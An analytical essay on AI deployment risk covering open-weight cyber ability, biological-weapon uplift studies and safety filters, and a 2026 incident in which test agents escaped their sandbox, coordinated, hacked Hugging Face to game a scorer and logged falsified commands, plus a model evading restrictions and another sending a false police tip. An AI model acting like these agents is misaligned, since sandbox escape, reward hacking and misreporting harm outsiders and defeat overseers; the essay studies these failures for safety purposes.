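Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could close the spies' accounts, add a filter to Fable and switch Fable off. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists such measures for developers to prepare in advance. Developers can ban certain users, limit how much anyone uses the model, disable some of its abilities, forbid some uses or shut it down. The paper adds that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for models with open weights.

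A developer planning to publish a model's weights therefore has to reduce the danger beforehand. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material prevented about a sixth of the increase between the two models.

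One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking draws on general programming skill. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning, which most customers also want. A developer can leave descriptions of attacks out of the training data, but it can't remove the ability to understand how a program works without making the model worse at writing programs. Users with enough skill and computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

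Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. That left very little time for anyone to discover misuse. Anthropic needed ten days just to trace the 2025 campaign after noticing it.

The case for open release is still serious. Most of the world's software does not belong to Anthropic's partners, and a volunteer in Nairobi or a hospital in Lisbon may need an AI model to check their code as much as Microsoft does. With open weights, they can do this without applying for access or sending confidential code to another company. Independent researchers can also study the model in ways that a hosted service does not allow. Open weights also protect users from losing access, because no government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. In the Fable episode, as Mishcon de Reya pointed out, the US government showed that it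 could withdraw a leading model from every foreign customer, including those who depended on it.

Wide access can help defenders. CyberScoop reported that business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. But Anthropic hosted that model, so it could still watch for misuse and cut off attackers. Open weights add privacy, independence and protection from a foreign government's orders. Those advantages matter most where the model adds little to what attackers can already do with existing tools.

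If a model finds flaws that no other tool can find, its developer could wait to publish the weights until defenders have patched most of them. With ordinary software, that might take months if maintainers get enough help. If the model could rediscover the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December, the developer would have to wait until organisations had replaced the affected methods, which many have barely begun to do.

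## Biological weapons: why developers act before any misuse is seen

AI developers usually give biological weapons as their main example of misuse to prevent in advance, because a single attack with a contagious virus could kill a very large number of people. People have no protection against a new disease that is comparable to a software patch. A vaccine takes months to develop and produce at best, and the infection can spread in the meantime.

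Preparation is also easy to hide, because medicine uses much of the same knowledge and equipment. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Even a deliberate release can resemble a natural outbreak. People falling ill could therefore be the first visible sign that somebody had misused an AI model, and doctors might not recognise the illness as the result of an attack.

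### How little a quiet year proves

A developer may be tempted to treat a year without an attack as evidence that its model is safe. If attacks happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is

e^(−λt)

If people could expect one attack every ten years, λ is 0.1, and the chance of a year without one is about 90%.

| Average frequency of attacks | No attack in 1 year | No attack in 3 years | No attack in 10 years |
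|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 years | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| One in 10 years | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| One in 100 years | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A year without an attack is almost as likely if attacks happen once a decade on average as if they happen once a century. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 48% after such a year. But if each attack killed 100,000 people, the higher rate would mean an average of 10,000 deaths a year and the lower one 1,000.

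Developers would have to see no attacks for about 30 years to be reasonably sure that attacks happen less than once a decade on average, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance of 30 years without one. They replace their models far more often than that. OpenAI also expects that an attacker would have to use a model persistently for weeks or months, so the attack might come only after that model had been replaced. With biological weapons, small-scale misuse is also less likely to give the warning that Stein-Perlman hopes for, because an attack with a contagious virus may not stay small.

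### Two decisions made without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's policy requires them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but could no longer rule it out. The model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stood in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

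Under Anthropic's policy, stricter protections apply unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic also wanted to develop and test the protections before it needed them. In effect, it was using release to learn about its safeguards while the model was probably not yet very dangerous.

The main addition was a set of language-model filters that read users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. Slower, more accurate software checked conversations afterwards. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report ways past the filters, and worked with specialist firms that watched public forums and black markets for such methods. To protect the model's weights from theft, it put in place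 more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access and limits on how quickly data can leave its systems.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites and run programs for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as "High" for biological risk, meaning that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm using a known threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

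The evidence OpenAI did have was mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, gave the model ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Seven experts who tried it for several hours thought it could shorten days of research to minutes, but also caught errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

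OpenAI decided to act because its previous models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better. A company that waited for one large jump could pass the threshold without ever seeing a reason to stop.

Both companies concentrated on universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards whatever the user asks. Making a weapon involves many difficult steps, so someone who occasionally gets a forbidden answer gains little. A universal jailbreak would help them at every step.

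OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions for research that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. One filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second model judged whether each answer was safe to show. On OpenAI's hardest test questions, training alone left 12% of answers unsafe. The first filter missed 4% of biology content, and the second missed 16% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If these failures were independent, about a fifth of the unsafe answers would get past the filters, and users would receive unsafe answers to roughly 2% of the test questions. The failures probably aren't independent, because an attacker looks for a method that defeats every layer. OpenAI also tested each layer on different material, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

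Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. The company accepted that people might find others later. It relied on attacks being hard to find, on account bans and on a programme that rewarded selected researchers for reporting them.

OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary classification the following month. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called this a model for other developers. Anthropic's precaution was also reversible, since the company said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Nobody could reverse an epidemic that resulted from wrongly judging the model safe.

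### How much AI helps a novice

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with the tools already available. Expert-level test scores are one reason to expect it. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a novice may not know what to ask the model, or may not notice when it is wrong.

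For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI had novices do biology tasks on computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, and 47 with a technical background and programming experience did longer tasks, mostly one each. Across eight sets of tasks, people with access to AI were roughly four times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. One exception was a virology task for which everyone received a key scientific paper. Scale AI thought the paper had probably left less for the AI to add. Nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

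That study involved no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. Their tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. They received no instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using AI.

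Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

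These results make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but they are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

A second analysis suggests that the models' mistakes were part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right DNA pieces from a supplied collection and then assemble them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of the group finished the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and then used the wrong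 ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, and lack of manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same rate as those who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models.

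The UK's AI Security Institute reported larger effects than the American trial. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Some models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference.

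*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard biology questions no longer provide new information about the best models. The models' recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

Hong and colleagues published the results of the American trial in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for the results, it would have had to delay the model until then or sell it with weaker protections in the meantime. The stronger protections may have prevented little misuse by novices in 2025, but nobody could have known that when Anthropic had to decide.

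### Whether skill and materials are the real limit

Many scientists doubt that a chatbot removes the main obstacles to making a weapon. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition reported in September 2026 that quite a few of them consider existing precautions sufficient. Sceptics point to tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner may have to see many dishes of them before recognising a problem.

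The American trial supports this view because few participants completed the central tasks even with AI, and the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised separate stages without joining them into one process. An attacker working alone would have to find a place to work, obtain the materials without attracting attention and complete every stage, so someone who succeeds at one stage may still be very far from a weapon.

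Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that sceptics treat very different skills as one obstacle. Handling basic instruments takes days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, carrying out a procedure reliably takes weeks or months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year. Their argument is persuasive about how quickly people can learn those skills, but less persuasive about whether the skills are enough, because even people who had eight weeks and an equipped laboratory in the trial usually failed.

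Access to materials may also be a weaker barrier than the sceptics hope. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) points to gaps in the screening of DNA orders and in US federal rules for risky research. Closing those gaps would help against attackers whichever AI model they used, if any. It would also reduce the harm a failed AI safeguard could do, so it makes sense both to close the gaps and to maintain AI safeguards.

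The argument about hands-on skill applies least to people who already have that skill. OpenAI considered experts as well as novices when it planned its safeguards. A trained scientist with a laboratory may gain less than a novice from basic instructions but much more from help with planning, data analysis and a large scientific literature. Such people are far fewer than novices, and most don't want to hurt anyone, but trials with beginners provide almost no evidence of how much AI would help those who do.

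### What release can safely reveal

After releasing a model, a developer can learn that a safeguard is failing long before anyone makes a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that it had found on its services and considered potentially dangerous. The cases involved working scientists, and the company did not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because it could not establish their purpose and did not want to endanger them.

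In one case from May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, though the work could also have helped researchers develop vaccines. Anthropic investigated because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused.

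Anthropic banned the accounts it found, worked with partners to shut down the relay networks, and warned other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days and later used Claude to write much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic's filter had worked, but the company had failed to keep the operator from using Claude. A bounty programme with set test questions would probably have missed this failure, because it only tests whether a filter blocks an answer, not what a determined customer does afterwards.

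In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about altering bird flu. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly provided clerical help with study design and data analysis. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

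The last two cases concerned toxins, and the filters let most of the work through by design. Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify a user's purpose from technical questions like these. It now thinks developers should offer their models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

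These discoveries did not depend on anyone carrying out an attack, and they gave Anthropic reasons to change its filters, account checks and rules about customers whose data it does not keep. But some of the activity went through services that kept no record of conversations, and the number of similar cases Anthropic missed is unknown. Fixing a safeguard also does not take back dangerous information that someone has already obtained. Learning about safeguards from real users is therefore acceptable only when other barriers are likely to stop someone who gets past one safeguard.

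Public release can't safely reveal how much harm a biological attack would do, because the harm could be observed directly only if an attack happened. Researchers have to estimate that harm from past epidemics, known diseases and models of how infections spread. They can measure uplift separately, using harmless tasks like those in the American trial. Both kinds of estimate are uncertain, but a real attack would be an unacceptable way to improve them. Anthropic did not present its five cases as evidence that an attack was imminent. A recent 30-day check of activity linked to institutions of hostile states had found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

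### What refusals cost biologists

Blocking dangerous biology also blocks some useful biology. OpenAI's definition of high-risk research includes work on vaccines and medicines, because the same methods can be used to make a weapon. The company set its filters to catch as much dangerous material as possible, accepting that they would stop some harmless work. On its difficult test set, about 35% of what the second filter flagged was acceptable. Ordinary scientific questions are easier to judge than those in the test, but there are far more of them.

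Even an accurate filter can block many legitimate users for each dangerous one. Suppose a million conversations about biology include ten dangerous ones, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless conversations, or more than 1,100 for each dangerous one. That could be justified to prevent an epidemic if most people lost only a few minutes. It would be much harder to defend if the filter delayed researchers trying to stop an outbreak.

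Both companies offer exemptions to vetted users, which should reduce this burden. Anthropic can relax particular filters for organisations it has checked, and OpenAI said it was building a programme that would give trusted life scientists detailed answers while still blocking help with weapons. The remaining burden falls more on people who find it hard to prove who they are, such as a new company, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a country the developer does not serve. A filter can also push legitimate users towards models with weaker safeguards, as happened with the scientists on the reselling platform.

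Developers can still safely leave wrongful refusals for users to discover. A biologist whose question is refused knows at once, can complain and can often find the answer elsewhere. Anthropic said it would use such feedback to refine its filters. If developers answer complaints quickly and keep a faster route open for public-health emergencies, they can start with strict filters on a new model and relax them as they learn which refusals were unnecessary.

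## The Hugging Face incident: AI agents that escaped a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Filters and account checks, which limit what users can do with a model, did not help because no user had asked the agents to do this. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released and did not plan to release, so a fault in the model harmed outsiders even though no member of the public had ever used it.

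### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

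Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents exchanged messages and reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses they found in the software meant to isolate them.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of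 jobs to the others. Some agents ran experiments that would give the group information but were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the software would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have handed in the flags and passed.

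Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI's simulated robot also reward hacked when it put its hand in front of the camera, but it could not hurt anyone. Many of the July agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent's conclusion, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did, so a developer can't rely on agents to report each other.

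OpenAI had planned thousands of small, separate trials. Once the agents could share discoveries, they could all use a weakness that one of them had found. The failure spread within hours, whereas Wildavsky's defence of trial and error assumed that a failure in one part would not spread.

### Seven weeks of early signs

The attack followed two months of similar behaviour, some of which OpenAI's staff had seen.

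| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff find agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym run, and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Staff take a damaged internal service offline and find that agents had taken control of it |
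| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

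The break-in came about 46 days after an OpenAI team noticed the forbidden messages and internet use, and 14 days after the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, OpenAI noticed at least two precursors but had no effective warning, because what its staff saw did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

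The staff also misjudged what needed fixing. In early July they treated the episode as a security problem, closed the weaknesses they had found, and restarted the tests two days after taking the service offline. The model had not changed, and its agents found another weakness the next day. Patching works well for flaws that someone might find by chance, but much less well when thousands of agents keep searching for new ones.

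Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort through security records, flagged the attack within days. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, though only as a customer worried about its own data.

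OpenAI made its discovery two days later because of a different attack. Agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own research systems since 13 July, which set off the alert. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for about six days by then, so OpenAI's monitoring did nothing to limit it. That attack had died down largely because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then.

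### The damage and the response

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access keys, which created a little work for a great many people.

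Most of this harm was recoverable. One exception is a small amount of private data that an agent copied into a public dataset. Hugging Face can delete the dataset, but someone may have saved a copy first.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, on its own machines. The model helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. The incident shows that safeguards can hinder defenders when they can't distinguish them from attackers, and that open-weight models can give defenders an alternative.

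On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked OpenAI to publish the details of the hack so others could study them. A month later, OpenAI published much of what he wanted to know.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it blocked the test from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It then shut down the whole family of research models and paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the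 alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test on 27 June if someone had rated the alert about it as severe.

### Why internal use can harm outsiders

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had warned about this kind of failure 18 months earlier, making a similar point to Korzekwa's about checks that come too late. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. But before a powerful AI is released, thieves may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or it may act on aims that nobody gave it. METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, monitoring internal use, and telling the public more about unreleased models. It also pointed out that even if a developer stops using a model, the weights can be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them.

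Any check that applied only to models about to be released would have missed the research model in the July attack. That model also had fewer protections than the models OpenAI's customers use. OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. As a very rough guide, a hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven. Seven might have achieved nothing, or they might have been enough to start the message board, since a single agent started it.

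The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Customers used it with its safeguards on, so their experience was poor evidence of how it would behave with the safeguards off. Developers need to know this because safeguards sometimes fail. They have to find out in a laboratory that can contain the model even if it tries to escape.

OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then. An extra day would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and the staff who saw the earlier alert did not stop it.

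Monitoring also depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, at least one recorded command differed from the one the agent had actually run. The cases were minor, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the aim was to fool the scoring software rather than people, but people rely on the same records. The researchers had a few weeks to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and gave much of the work to AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the researchers admitting that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

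### A lesson or a last warning

At the DealBook summit on 18 November 2026, Altman defended iterative deployment, called the agents' break-ins lessons and argued that AI has to come into contact with reality, according to a New York Times report relayed by 凤凰网. But in a September interview with Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he had said he expected companies like his to have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that a month after that interview, he said people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand in return for AI's benefits, but not catastrophic ones.

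OpenAI learned things in July that its planned tests had not shown, such as how readily agents with different tasks would work together. But it could have learned most of this from the message board in May, before any of the agents had hacked another company. The July attack also did not fit Altman's description of a risk worth accepting, because OpenAI had not understood the risk before it ran the test. The incident is weak support for releasing models to the public, since the failure happened without a release. It supports running trials under close watch, which OpenAI did not do in this case.

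Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and feared it might be the last clear one, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up the problem. In a passage quoted by Platformer, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would begin with the AI company itself. She expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a company. They could then draw newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them.

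Cotra's percentage is a judgement, and nobody knows how hard the remaining steps would be. The July agents often got in each other's way, and they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. But they made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI still took 11 days to notice them after they regained internet access on 8 July. Her argument about hiding seems the strongest part to methodical readers of the record, because the agents would not need to become much more capable, only to change whom they try to fool.

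The outside investigation covered little after 13 July, so it did not examine the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which they gained full control of a group of research computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence did not rule out that the agents had left copies of themselves running there, or even taken their own weights out of the company, though Platformer reports that he doubted they had. It would be reassuring if outside investigators confirmed that they had not.

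In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) agrees that the incident did little harm, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable group of agents that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This risk is one of his two reasons for wanting developers to slow down.

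The forecast is only Amodei's opinion, and it barely covers defenders, who will also have better models. He also runs a competitor of OpenAI, though he wants the same limits for his own company. The rest of the argument does not depend on his dates. The loss was small because the agents were trying to get a better test score and because their runs happened to end, and OpenAI had planned neither as a safeguard. A developer that did nothing to limit one loss can't take its small size as evidence that the next will be small.

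### Milder failures in other tests

OpenAI handled another unreleased model better. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. A few staff used it under monitoring. It kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped.

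In one test the model had to improve the training of a small language model, a task taken from a public competition. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions said to post them on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and posted the results on GitHub. In another case it got around a security scanner to look for other entrants' private solutions, and described openly what it was doing.

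OpenAI paused the model, turned these failures into new tests and trained it to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions, since each step can look harmless by itself. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company then gave staff limited access again and reported seeing no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the following weeks.

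This is iterative deployment working as its supporters describe, with a few trained employees in place of the public. Even so, by the time OpenAI closed the GitHub post, which it did quickly, other competitors had already read it, and several later record-setting entries used the model's method. The leaked idea was useful and did no harm, but closing the page would not have fully contained a leaked password or a patient's records either.

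OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It argued that limited, monitored use had let it find problems before giving more people access. That was true of the long-running model, and it helps to explain the Hugging Face incident, where the monitoring was missing and staff let the test continue.

A smaller failure at Anthropic took much longer to come to light. In October 2026 the company disclosed that Claude, during tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic described the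 overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

The harm was small because the police did not believe the tip. A more convincing one could have sent detectives to an innocent person's home. The model was weaker than the ones in the Hugging Face attack, so the case also suggests that how long detection takes depends less on a model's ability than on whether anyone is checking. Hugging Face had reason to watch for intruders and found them in days, but police have little reason to suspect that a strange tip came from an AI company's test.

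These are probably not the only such incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions that OpenAI's models hacked an Australian government system, and that in four cases Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. In October Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Nobody outside the companies can tell how many incidents the companies have not yet noticed.

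### When withdrawal itself may fail

OpenAI could end the July attack because the agents were running on its computers. With autonomous replication, an AI agent would copy itself to other machines and keep itself running there without human help, so the copies would remain after the developer switched off its own version.

To do this, an agent would have to obtain money or computing power, get hold of its own weights, set itself up on a new machine, and keep running without anyone removing it. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests these abilities separately in 20 groups of tasks. The best of the five models it tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given ten attempts, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers online and copy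 weights from weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and building a set-up that would last.

Models improved quickly at these tasks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that year, gives success rates of over 60% for two leading models, compared with less than 5% for 2023 models. The institute still considered a real attempt unlikely to succeed. One reason is that an agent would need all of the abilities together. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. A failed step in the real world might also alert someone, whereas in a test the model can try again.

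These results come from old models, and the Hugging Face attack gives two reasons to think they understate the present risk. The July agents found new weaknesses in well-protected systems, which is harder than copying files from poorly protected ones. They also worked as a group, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability would have been unlikely to reach, an advantage that testing one agent at a time would miss.

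Whether copies could survive a serious effort to remove them is less clear. A simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that each copy makes new copies at a steady rate, that defenders remove copies at a steady rate, and that R is the average number of new copies each one makes before its removal. If R is 1 or less, the copies eventually die out. If R is greater than 1, the chance that defenders remove them all, starting from n copies, is

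(1/R)^n

| New copies made before removal (R) | Starting from 1 copy | From 5 copies | From 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | Almost 0% |

The values are invented, but they show why early discovery matters. With R at 1.25, defenders will probably win if they find a single copy but almost certainly lose if they find 20. They will still win after a late start if they start removing copies faster than new ones appear.

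There are good reasons to expect defenders to manage that, at least for the largest models. These models need many expensive chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners notice unpaid bills and unexplained use. The copies would have to earn or steal enough to keep running while companies and governments searched for them with newer models. They would probably share some recognisable feature, so discovering one could lead to the removal of many at once. The formula does not account for this.

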